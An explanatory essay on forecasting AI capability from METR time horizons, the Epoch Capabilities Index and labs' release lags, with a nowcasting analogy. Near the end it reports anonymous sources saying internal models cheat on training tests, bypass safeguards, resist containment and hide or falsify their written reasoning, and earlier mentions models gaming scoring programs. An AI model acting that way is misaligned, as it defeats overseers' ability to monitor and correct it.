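# Short-range forecasts of AI capability from lab results and trend lines

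## How an AI capability trend line is made

Forecasters make an AI capability trend line by plotting the test scores of successive AI models against time and fitting a line to them. They then extend the line past the last score to get a forecast. The method is appealing for forecasts of up to about a year because it requires no theory of why models improve, only the assumption that they will keep improving at roughly the same rate. Two organisations publish the best-known graphs. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long a software task a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single index.

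### From training to a dot

Each dot on such a graph is one model. GPT-4's dot sits at March 2023, when OpenAI released it, though the model existed in some form in August 2022. OpenAI finished pretraining it (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) about seven months before the release, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. The company reported spending six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration, which *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites as an example of a lab keeping a development to itself. OpenAI's own staff could use the model during that time. After the release, METR, an outside evaluator, put GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes on its first set of tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision with more tasks, lowered the figure to 3.5 minutes.

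*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's graph, plots each model at its release date, defined as the day the lab first publicly announced it. Outsiders can usually start using the model that same day. If access opens later, the dot still goes at the announcement date.

Newer models pass through the same stages. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that labs use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months of testing before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The order can vary, though. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for AI companies (2025) allowed for outside safety tests that finish before broad internal use, after it, or partly before.

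Measuring a model also takes time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its graph, describes a process that takes at least one to two weeks. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds back the results of its actions. They test this set-up on a few practice tasks, fix spurious failures, and then launch six independent runs on every task in a larger test set. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring program instead of doing the work, and human reviewers settle the doubtful ones. If METR gets early access, it can do this before release and publish at once, as it did when OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but METR did not add it until February 3, 2026. Some models are missing from the graph. In mid-2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7,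 Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as not yet measured, and METR warns readers not to treat its reporting as "a complete record of the most capable models".

Four terms help distinguish these dates. The *public frontier* is the best capability among models that outsiders can use on a given date. The *internal frontier* is the best capability among all models that exist on that date, including unreleased ones, so it is never lower than the public frontier. *Release lag* is the time between a model becoming usable inside its lab and its public release (about six months for GPT-4). *Measurement lag* is the time between that release and when an evaluator publishes a score.

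"Internal" can describe a model that a lab deploys internally or one that it has not released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends separating the two, because labs often give privileged work to the same model they sell. Only unreleased models can put a lab's internal frontier ahead of the public one. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a lab may use a model internally for its whole lifetime without releasing it.

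METR's and Epoch's graphs track the most capable public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports METR's latest results, also covers public models.

### The time horizon

The vertical axis of METR's chart shows a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the original set, the shortest tasks took seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task took 56 minutes and involved writing a program to convert data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the long tasks was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, which took eight hours. The 2026 revision has 228 tasks.

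To find a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people took 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow success. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

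The model then attempts the tasks, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to that decline:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and the fit estimates $h$ and $\beta$ for each model. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon. $\beta$ sets how sharply the success rate changes around that point.

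Take an invented model with these results:

| Human time for the task | Share of runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

A curve with $h$ = 60 minutes and $\beta$ = 0.7 passes through all four points. At 15 minutes, for example, $\log_2(60/15) = 2$, and $\sigma(0.7 \times 2)$ is 0.80. The model's time horizon is therefore one hour, even though none of the tasks in the table takes an hour. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter as long. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

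The method depends on tasks on both sides of the crossing point. If a model passes most of even the longest tasks, the data barely constrain the curve at longer task lengths, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours on the 228-task set unreliable.

The number measures how hard the tasks are for a human, though people often misread it as how long the model works. When AI agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than a person would. The model's reliability also varies among tasks of the same length, so it doesn't have an even chance at each one. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is closer to a new contractor than to an employee who already knows the project.

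### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch has to join benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale to follow progress for longer than a single benchmark allows. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and it is informative only while models get some of it right and some of it wrong. Once the best models all score near 100%, their scores no longer show which is better. Researchers call this saturation, and many benchmarks reach it within a year or two.

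Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They give each model $m$ an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes that point. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where players and puzzles can be rated on the same scale.

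Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so the fit has to estimate both from the scores. For example, suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark X, model B scores 88% on X and 50% on a hard benchmark Y, and no one has tested A on Y. If both slopes are 1, A's ability equals X's difficulty, B's ability is two units higher (since $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88), and Y's difficulty equals B's ability. A is therefore two units below Y and should score about 12% on it. B's results on both benchmarks make it possible to place X and Y on the same scale.

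In the real calculation, a computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the actual ones as closely as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but that was enough because different models had taken some of the same benchmarks.

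Only differences in ability carry meaning in this formula. Add one unit to every ability and every difficulty, and each prediction stays the same. Someone has to pick the zero point and the size of a unit, and for the published index Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value. Since Epoch fits everything jointly, a model's value can shift a little when new results come in for other models. (Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and internal models.)

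The two scales trade off against each other, as Nguyen and Fithian observe: the time horizon comes in units anyone can understand, while the ECI can take in many more kinds of test but yields an abstract number. They agree fairly well on which models are better and by how much. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their original scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), through the conversion

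$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

The conversion gives GPT-4, with an ability of 1.60, a time horizon of just under four minutes, and GPT-5, with an ability of 2.65, one of about three hours. METR's January 2026 measurements were 3.5 minutes and a little over three and a half hours. The match is somewhat weaker evidence for the conversion than it seems, because Ho and colleagues derived the conversion from METR's earlier figures for a random 60% of the models that had both an ability score and a METR time horizon.

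### Drawing the line

Time horizons span an enormous range. GPT-2, from 2019, managed two-second tasks, and o3, from 2025, managed tasks of 110 minutes. On an ordinary axis nearly every model before 2024 would lie flat along the bottom. METR therefore uses a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen. A straight line on this axis climbs the same distance every month, so it multiplies the time horizon by the same factor every month. In symbols, if the horizon is $h_0$ at the start and the doubling time is $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

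$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to models from 2019 to early 2025 and got a doubling time of 207 days, though fits to newer models give shorter doubling times. At 207 days, a one-hour horizon becomes two hours after about seven months and 3.4 hours after a year. If the dots bend upwards from the line, the doubling time is shrinking.

METR calculates each model's time horizon without using its release date, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, and adds the dates only when it plots the results. The steady growth is therefore a pattern METR found in the data rather than one its method imposed. The ECI doesn't need a logarithmic axis. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so steady doubling on METR's graph should look like a straight line on Epoch's linear axis.

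Both groups usually fit only record-setters, models that scored strictly higher than every earlier release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls this rule "SOTA on release", for state of the art. They do this because labs also release many small, cheap models that were never meant to be the best. GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024 with an ability of 1.66 on Ho and colleagues' scale, a month after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 1.81. Including it would lower the trend line without adding any information about the frontier. When METR revised its tasks, it similarly left out some older models because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend.

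The rule makes the line depend on the order and timing of releases. A model finished months ago sets no record if a better rival comes out first. The frequency of releases also matters, at least for forecasters who track the best score available on each day. When releases are rare, that score stays flat for months while the labs' unreleased work improves. If releases then become more frequent, the score tracks the unreleased work more closely, and the catching-up can look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing sloped lines between records instead of flat steps, and its broad conclusions held.

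### Three questions for one line

Forecasters use the same trend line to answer three questions: what the best public model will be able to do by a given date, what the best model inside labs can already do, and what the best model inside labs will be able to do by that date, whether or not it is public.

Forecasts for the public and internal frontiers can differ widely. Suppose the best public model has a time horizon of ten hours, the doubling time is four months, and labs release each record-setting model two months after they can first use it. The trend line then puts the public frontier at about 28 hours in six months. Labs can already use the model that will hold the public record in two months, so the internal frontier is about 14 hours today and will be 40 hours in six months. All three figures depend on the trend continuing, and the two internal ones also depend on the release lag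 staying at two months.

Which question matters depends on who is asking. A company planning next year's products needs the answer to the first. Someone worried about thieves stealing a lab's best model needs the second, and someone asking when AI might speed up a lab's own research needs the third. A bet on what METR's graph will show on a given day involves a slightly different question, because METR may publish a model's score after that day even if the model came out before it.

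Only the first question has an answer that outsiders can reliably check later. They can check a forecast of the internal frontier if the lab eventually releases the model and says when it was ready, but labs may stop releasing their most capable models. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the point expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected labs to deploy them publicly. A model that is never released would normally not appear as a dot on the trend line, however capable it was.

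## How a delay before release shifts and bends the line

The graph places each released model at its release date, which is later than the day the lab could first use it. This delay shifts the whole line to the right. The slope is still correct if the delay is the same for every model, but a delay that changes over time makes the slope wrong too.

### A constant lag

Assume that the internal frontier doubles every $d$ months, and that labs release each record-setting model $L$ months after they can first use it. Write $I(t)$ for the time horizon of the best internal model in month $t$, and $P(t)$ for that of the best public one. Today's best public model was the best internal model $L$ months ago:

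$$P(t) = I(t-L)$$

The internal frontier has since gone through $L/d$ further doublings, so its lead over the public frontier is

$$\frac{I(t)}{P(t)} = 2^{L/d}$$

Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. With a three-month lag, $L/d$ is 0.83 and the factor is 1.78, which makes the internal frontier about 48 hours. At a doubling time of seven months, which is roughly what METR found for 2019 to 2025, the same three months are worth less than half a doubling and the internal frontier is about 36 hours. Other lags give these figures:

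| Release lag | Internal frontier if the doubling time is 3.6 months | Internal frontier if it is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 33 hours | 30 hours |
| 3 months | 48 hours | 36 hours |
| 6 months | 86 hours | 49 hours |

How far ahead the labs are depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the lag. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that as progress speeds up in the coming years, the same lag will mean a larger gap in capability.

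A forecast of future public releases doesn't need the lag at all. Over the next $s$ months the public frontier grows by

$$\frac{P(t+s)}{P(t)} = \frac{I(t+s-L)}{I(t-L)} = 2^{s/d}$$

and $L$ has dropped out. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the public frontier goes from 27 hours to about 86 in six months, whether labs hold their models for one month or ten. The mistake comes when someone takes the top of the line as the best that AI can do today. With a three-month lag, the better estimate of today's internal frontier is the value of the public line three months from now. For the internal frontier in six months, it is the value of the public line in nine, or about 153 hours.

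Two complications make the real gap larger than $2^{L/d}$. First, the formula treats growth as smooth, while the public record stays flat between releases. If labs release a record-setting model every three months, with a three-month lag, and keep improving their internal models in between, the internal frontier is 1.78 times the public one just after a release. Just before the next release, it is 3.17 times the public one, because the lab built the best public model six months earlier.

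Second, the public model may be a weaker version of the internal one. An interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected labs to keep a large model to themselves, train cheaper models to imitate it (distillation), and sell those. If the version on sale always has half the time horizon of the original, the public trend line still has the right slope, but the gap doubles, as if the lag were one doubling time longer. In the example with 27 public hours and a three-month lag, the internal frontier would be about 96 hours instead of 48.

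### A changing lag

Now let the lag vary, and write $L(t)$ for the lag of a model released in month $t$. That model was ready in month $t - L(t)$. On a logarithmic axis with height counted in doublings, its dot sits at $(t - L(t))/d$ plus a constant. The slope that outsiders see is the rate at which this height changes with the release date:

$$\text{apparent slope} = \frac{1}{d}\left(1 - \frac{dL}{dt}\right)$$

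The true slope is $1/d$, and the apparent doubling time is $d$ divided by the bracket. The bracket is less than one when the lag is growing and greater than one when it is shrinking.

If the lag between a model being ready and its release grows from two months to five over a year, a model released in January was ready the previous November, and one released the following January was ready the August before. Twelve months of releases then cover only nine months of progress, so the apparent slope is three quarters of the true one, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months looks like 4.8.

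A shrinking lag has the opposite effect. If the lag falls from seven months to two over two years, the releases in that period cover 29 months of progress, which is the 24 months that passed plus the five months cut from the lag. Progress looks about 21% faster than it is, and a doubling time of 3.6 months looks like 3.0 months.

(The rate of change has to be per month of the release calendar. If the lag grows by three months between two models that were *ready* a year apart, the releases are fifteen months apart. Twelve months of progress then take fifteen months to appear, and 3.6 months looks like 4.5.)

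Unlike in these examples, forecasters know only the apparent slope and have to infer the true one. If labs had gradually cut their release delay from seven months to two over the period covered by METR's recent data points, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true one of about 4.4 months.

A lag that changes at a constant rate doesn't cause errors in forecasts of public releases alone. But a shrinking lag must eventually stop shrinking, and forecasts that extend the earlier trend will then be wrong. Once the lag is down to two months, public releases have only two months of lab progress left to catch up on. A forecaster who sees 3.0-month doublings and extends them from 27 hours will predict nearly 110 hours in six months, but if the lag stays at two months from now on, the public frontier will reach only 86 hours.

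A lag can grow without such a limit. If it grows by a month every month, the bracket is zero and the public line is flat. Outsiders would see the same flat line if labs stopped releasing better models.

Patel expects the lag to grow. Before a release, a lab has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure deployment with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model to do things customers want but its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. All this takes effort away from building the next model. Patel adds that labs may come to fear a public or government reaction to each new release. A more immediate reason is safety. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described internal debates in which many employees doubted that their labs could safely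 release the strongest models. An OpenAI spokesperson also said that new safety requirements could slow releases.

Some pressures could instead shorten the lag. Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views* mentioned the need to earn money from new capabilities and a culture of boasting about them. Regulation could also have this effect. Patel proposes that no lab may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. We can't calculate $dL/dt$ from arguments like these, but they are a reason not to assume it is zero.

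### Why outsiders see an acceleration late

A constant lag before release leaves the trend line's slope correct only while true progress is steady. Suppose the public frontier is at 27 hours, the lag is three months and the doubling time has long been seven months, which puts the internal frontier at 36 hours. Suppose also that progress inside the labs speeds up today to a doubling every 3.6 months.

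For the next three months, labs release models that were ready before the change, so the public frontier climbs along its old line to 36 hours. By then the internal frontier has reached 65 hours. A forecaster who extends the old line at this point expects the public frontier to reach 49 hours in another three months, but it will reach 65.

The first dot above the old line appears only after the measurement lag, and it may be noise. Forecasters need several such dots before they can tell a new slope from one model that scored high by chance.

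A growing lag can hide an acceleration completely. If the true doubling time falls from 4.8 months to 3.6 just as the lag starts to grow by three months a year, the plotted points stay on a line with a 4.8-month doubling time. Conversely, a lag that starts to shrink looks like an acceleration even if the labs' research is going no faster.

Something like the late discovery happened in November 2026, when METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on unusually deep access to the company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's central estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier,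 even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

Release lag is at most part of the explanation. Lifland and colleagues had been forecasting how much AI would speed up research, which a line through public scores doesn't measure directly. They also reached no firm conclusion about where their model had gone wrong. Still, evidence from inside a lab was the biggest single reason they changed their minds, and other outsiders can't check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

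### Forecasts shorter than the lag

When $s$ is smaller than $L$, the right-hand side of the equation $P(t+s) = I(t+s-L)$ refers to the past. With a three-month lag, the model that will hold the public record in two months has already been usable inside its lab for a month. To forecast the public frontier two months ahead, a forecaster has to predict which finished models the labs will release by then, but doesn't have to predict any research.

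Longer forecasts combine progress already made inside the labs with progress still to come. With the same lag, each accounts for half of the doublings in a six-month forecast. In the example that starts at 27 hours and ends at 86, the rise to 48 hours depends on release decisions about existing models, and the rise from 48 to 86 depends on both release decisions and future progress.

A finished but unreleased model can leave a forecaster with two possible outcomes. Suppose the public record is a 27-hour horizon, a lab has a 48-hour model ready, and there is a 70% chance that it will release the model within two months. The average of the possible outcomes is about 42 hours, but the record after two months will be either 27 or 48. Signs of an imminent release are a better guide to which it will be than a smooth line through past records.

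*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal use "upstream" of public release, because what companies decide now about their internal models determines which public systems exist later, and when. The people making those decisions know much more than forecasters do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the public learns what a system can do when it is released or shortly afterwards, and has no assurance that anyone has assessed internal systems in the same way. Even when outsiders test a model early, forecasters have to wait for the result, because METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public.

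### The comparison with nowcasting

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with recent data. People who fall ill today appear in the official figures days or weeks later, after a test and a report. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* explains that health authorities who look only at reported cases therefore struggle to see the current trend. If they sort cases by the day the illness began, the last few days always show too few cases, and a growing epidemic can seem to be in decline. Statisticians call this right truncation. The standard correction is nowcasting, which estimates the true current figure from incomplete reports.

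Let $n_{t,k}$ be the number of people who fell ill on day $t$ and whose cases the authorities recorded $k$ days later. If no report takes longer than $K$ days, the full count for day $t$ is

$$N_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} n_{t,k}$$

By the present day $T$, only the reports with a delay of up to $T-t$ days have arrived for day $t$. As *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* notes, the count so far is therefore biased downwards, and it can be corrected by estimating the missing reports from the distribution of delays. In the simplest version, if 40% of cases usually arrive within two days and 60 have arrived for the day before yesterday, the estimate for that day is 60 / 0.4 = 150. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Dutch public health institute both use these estimates, called nowcasts, on public dashboards, though *Baseline nowcasting methods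 for handling delays in epidemiological data* calls such corrections the exception.

The AI equivalent would be to move every dot from its release date back to the day the lab could first use the model. GPT-4's dot would move back by about six months. The last few months of the new graph would then be nearly empty, and the few models there would be the ones that labs had released unusually quickly. The average lag of recent models would also be too short, because models with long lags would still be missing from it. Epidemiologists allow for this bias when they estimate their delays.

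Nowcasting suits measurement lag quite well, because outsiders know that a model is out and when it came out, and METR usually adds a score later. Release lag is harder, mainly because the sum above runs only up to a finite delay. *A Bayesian Approach to Real-Time Monitoring and Forecasting of Chinese Foodborne Diseases* assumes a maximum delay, and even for AIDS, where *Nowcast-It* puts reporting delays at up to years, the cases in the sum are eventually reported. Some models may never be released, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* observes. A nowcast based on past releases could at best estimate the strongest existing model that labs will eventually release, which may be well below the internal frontier.

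A missing model also matters more than a missing flu case, because one unreleased model can account for the entire gap between the public and internal frontiers, while one unreported case hardly changes a count of thousands. There are far fewer record-setting models than flu cases, so any estimate of the usual delay is rough. Labs also choose the delay knowing what the model can do. If they hold back their most capable models the longest, estimates based on released models will understate the delay for those still unreleased.

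## How long labs keep models before releasing them

To estimate how capable labs' best internal models are from their best public ones, a forecaster needs to know the release lag, which labs rarely publish. Outsiders have pieced together dates for a handful of models from company announcements, staff posts and evaluators' reports, but the resulting lags aren't all measured from the same event.

### The known cases

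The release lag runs from a model's first use inside the lab to its release. Before release, the lab finishes pretraining, trains the model further to follow instructions and use tools (post-training), gives an early version to a small team, opens it to most employees, and settles on the version it will sell. Counting from the end of pretraining therefore overstates the lag, and counting from the final version understates it.

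| Model | Start of the count | End of the count | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Forerunner project Q* in existence, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Training, between January and April 2024 | Public release, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | The same, if the dates refer to this version | Public release, October 2024 | 6 to 9 months |
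| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version in use at Anthropic, late February 2026 | Announcement and restricted release, April 2026 | About 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Outside testers' access, mid-August 2026 or earlier | Deployment, about 1 September 2026 | At least 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | First use by OpenAI staff, date not public | Start of phased release, 3 September 2026 | Unknown |

The start date for o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, is especially uncertain. Redwood Research counts from November 2023 because a project called Q* already existed by then, but OpenAI may have had only a prototype for much of the ten months before release. Those ten months are how long the company kept a new capability secret, which is probably longer than it held the finished model.

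The main clue to how long Anthropic kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it is a remark by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that it had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had by then released two models under that name, and Amodei didn't say which one he meant or whether "training" included post-training. His remark therefore fits any lag from two to nine months between training and release.

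How long Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview before releasing it depends on what counts as a release. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, dates an early internal version to late February 2026, about six weeks before the announcement. In April, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic called the model released when comparing it with a later one, which makes the lag about six weeks. Redwood Research treats it as unreleased, so by its definition the lag had not ended. Redwood also puts only one month between internal deployment and the first published test results, perhaps because it counts from a later version.

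Later in 2026 Anthropic publicly released a model called Fable, which Patel treats as the public counterpart of Mythos. Anthropic then withdrew Fable for a time, which the lag formulas don't account for. The public frontier falls when a lab withdraws the best public model, but any dot already on the graph stays where it is.

METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before deployment, so the model was usable at least two weeks before its release. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1 and other models. Anthropic's own staff had probably been using the model for longer.

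Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how long it kept GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, although staff clearly had the model before customers did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations, and for paying ChatGPT users over the following days. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) dates the start of the rollout to 3 September. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that Business and Pro customers began to get the model a day later.

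On 5 September Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been "our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". In the same post, which Liberty (2026) quotes in *Living One Model Ahead*, he said the model had let the company bring some plans forward by six months. That figure refers to the product schedule, and Sottiaux didn't say when staff first got Astra.

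Safety work took up at least part of the wait. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the release began, rates Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI had earlier judged that Astra might reach that level and ran more tests before deciding that it did.

GPT-4 and Mythos Preview are the most comparable cases. OpenAI staff used GPT-4 for about six months before it opened to any paying ChatGPT subscriber in March 2023. Anthropic staff used Mythos Preview for about six weeks before its release, which was limited to users Anthropic chose. This difference in access weakens the comparison, and two cases from two companies are thin evidence for a trend.

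Better records of labs' internal models would reduce the uncertainty in the table. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report assesses the models the company had on 15 July, so it describes Anthropic's internal frontier on a known date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the cut-off. Redwood Research notes that California law also requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks of their internally deployed models. If such reports gave the date on which staff first used each model, and were public, they would remove most of the uncertainty.

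In its chart of Anthropic's models, METR dated each one by when most of the company's employees could use it. This is a sensible standard, though that date comes later than a small team's first use. The early version may also be weaker than the released one, so a forecaster who assigns the released model's score to the date employees got access could overstate what the lab had then.

### Why frequent releases don't prove a short lag

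Anthropic released at least four models between April and September 2026: Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7, Fable and Mythos 5.1. The interval between releases doesn't show how long the lab kept each model before releasing it. A lab could finish a model every month, keep each one for four months, and still release one every month, while another lab could release a single model a year on the day it is ready.

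Some releases don't advance the frontier. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced earlier, on Anthropic's own index. Opus 4.7 added to the number of releases without narrowing the gap between the best model inside Anthropic and the best one outside.

Frequency does affect how far behind the public is on average. Suppose a lab improves its internal models steadily, releases one every $T$ months, and holds each for $L$ months. Between releases the age of the best public model rises from $L$ to $L + T$ months, so its average age is

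$$L + \frac{T}{2}$$

If a lab holds each model for three months before release and releases one every six months, the public model is on average six months old. If the lab switches to monthly releases but still holds each model for three months, the average falls to 3.5 months, and outsiders are much closer to the internal frontier. More frequent releases can't bring the average below three months unless the lab also shortens the holding period.

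A lab may already have a more capable model internally on the day it releases one. On 8 September, five days after Astra's release began, OpenAI credited a mathematical proof to a next-generation model that it called "significantly more capable" than Astra.

### The case for short lags

Redwood Research argues that competition has made labs release models soon after they finish training and testing them. It thinks OpenAI's lead has shrunk so much since ChatGPT that the company probably can't risk holding back a leading model for seven months again. A lab that waits gives its rivals time to catch up and take its customers.

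Astra illustrates that pressure. OpenAI's own staff considered the model a major advantage over competitors, but the company released it anyway. Ruberry reports that at the launch, OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, a claim that wins customers only if they can use the model.

The Redwood post also estimates how much someone would learn by joining a leading AI company. Its author, a well-connected safety researcher, guesses that inside information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and company staff gave similar answers. The estimate covers safety techniques and company politics as well as model capabilities, so it isn't a measurement of the release lag. The author also considers early knowledge of capabilities less important than knowledge of how labs carry out safety work, and an employee sees mostly one company's secrets. Still, 2.5 months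 would be a surprisingly low answer if staff regularly had models a year ahead of the public's.

The same post predicts that the trend will reverse if one company pulls well ahead, for example because its AI systems are speeding up its research. A lab that is confident of its lead has less reason to release its best model and can keep it to help develop the next one.

### The case for a widening gap

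In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Acharya and Delaney argued that labs were increasingly keeping models considerably more capable than anything the public could use. They pointed to GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August after extensive internal testing, and to another OpenAI model that had achieved gold-medal results in mathematics but would not be available to the public for months. These examples show that a gap existed, but showing that it was growing would require comparable figures from earlier years, when OpenAI had already held GPT-4 and o1 for a long time before releasing them.

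The evidence from November 2026 is more direct but harder to check. Mills, reporting for the news site Axios, cites sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. According to the report, recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies, and the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some thought companies should stop training new ones.

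According to the sources, the problem comes partly from how labs train these models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating or bypassing safeguards. Researchers also used to read a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, in which case labs may hold a few models longer before releasing them. Otherwise, a lab that takes safety seriously may never release its best models.

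More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, but they are anonymous, and Mills gives no scores or dates for the models they describe. "Far more powerful" could mean one doubling of the time horizon or five. Employees who want their company to slow down may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. That kind of delay holds back the internal frontier as well as the public one, but it doesn't lengthen the release lag, because the lab doesn't have the model yet.

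Patel bases his forecast on incentives. He expects the benefits of releasing a model to shrink and the drawbacks to grow. In his view, the first lab to reach superintelligence will earn far more in the long run than it would from slightly more use of today's models, so serving customers becomes a distraction from getting there first.

To support this, Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness, in a passage that *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes. The firm estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. Patel concludes that these companies' main business is building better AI, and that at some point they will no longer need to serve users to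 continue.

The figures are consistent with Anthropic getting more and more value from its own models, but they don't show that it is holding models back for longer. It could use Claude heavily for its own research and still release every version within weeks. The remaining computing power, up to 30%, also serves customers whose payments help to fund the rest, so the company has a reason to keep releasing good models until it no longer needs the money.

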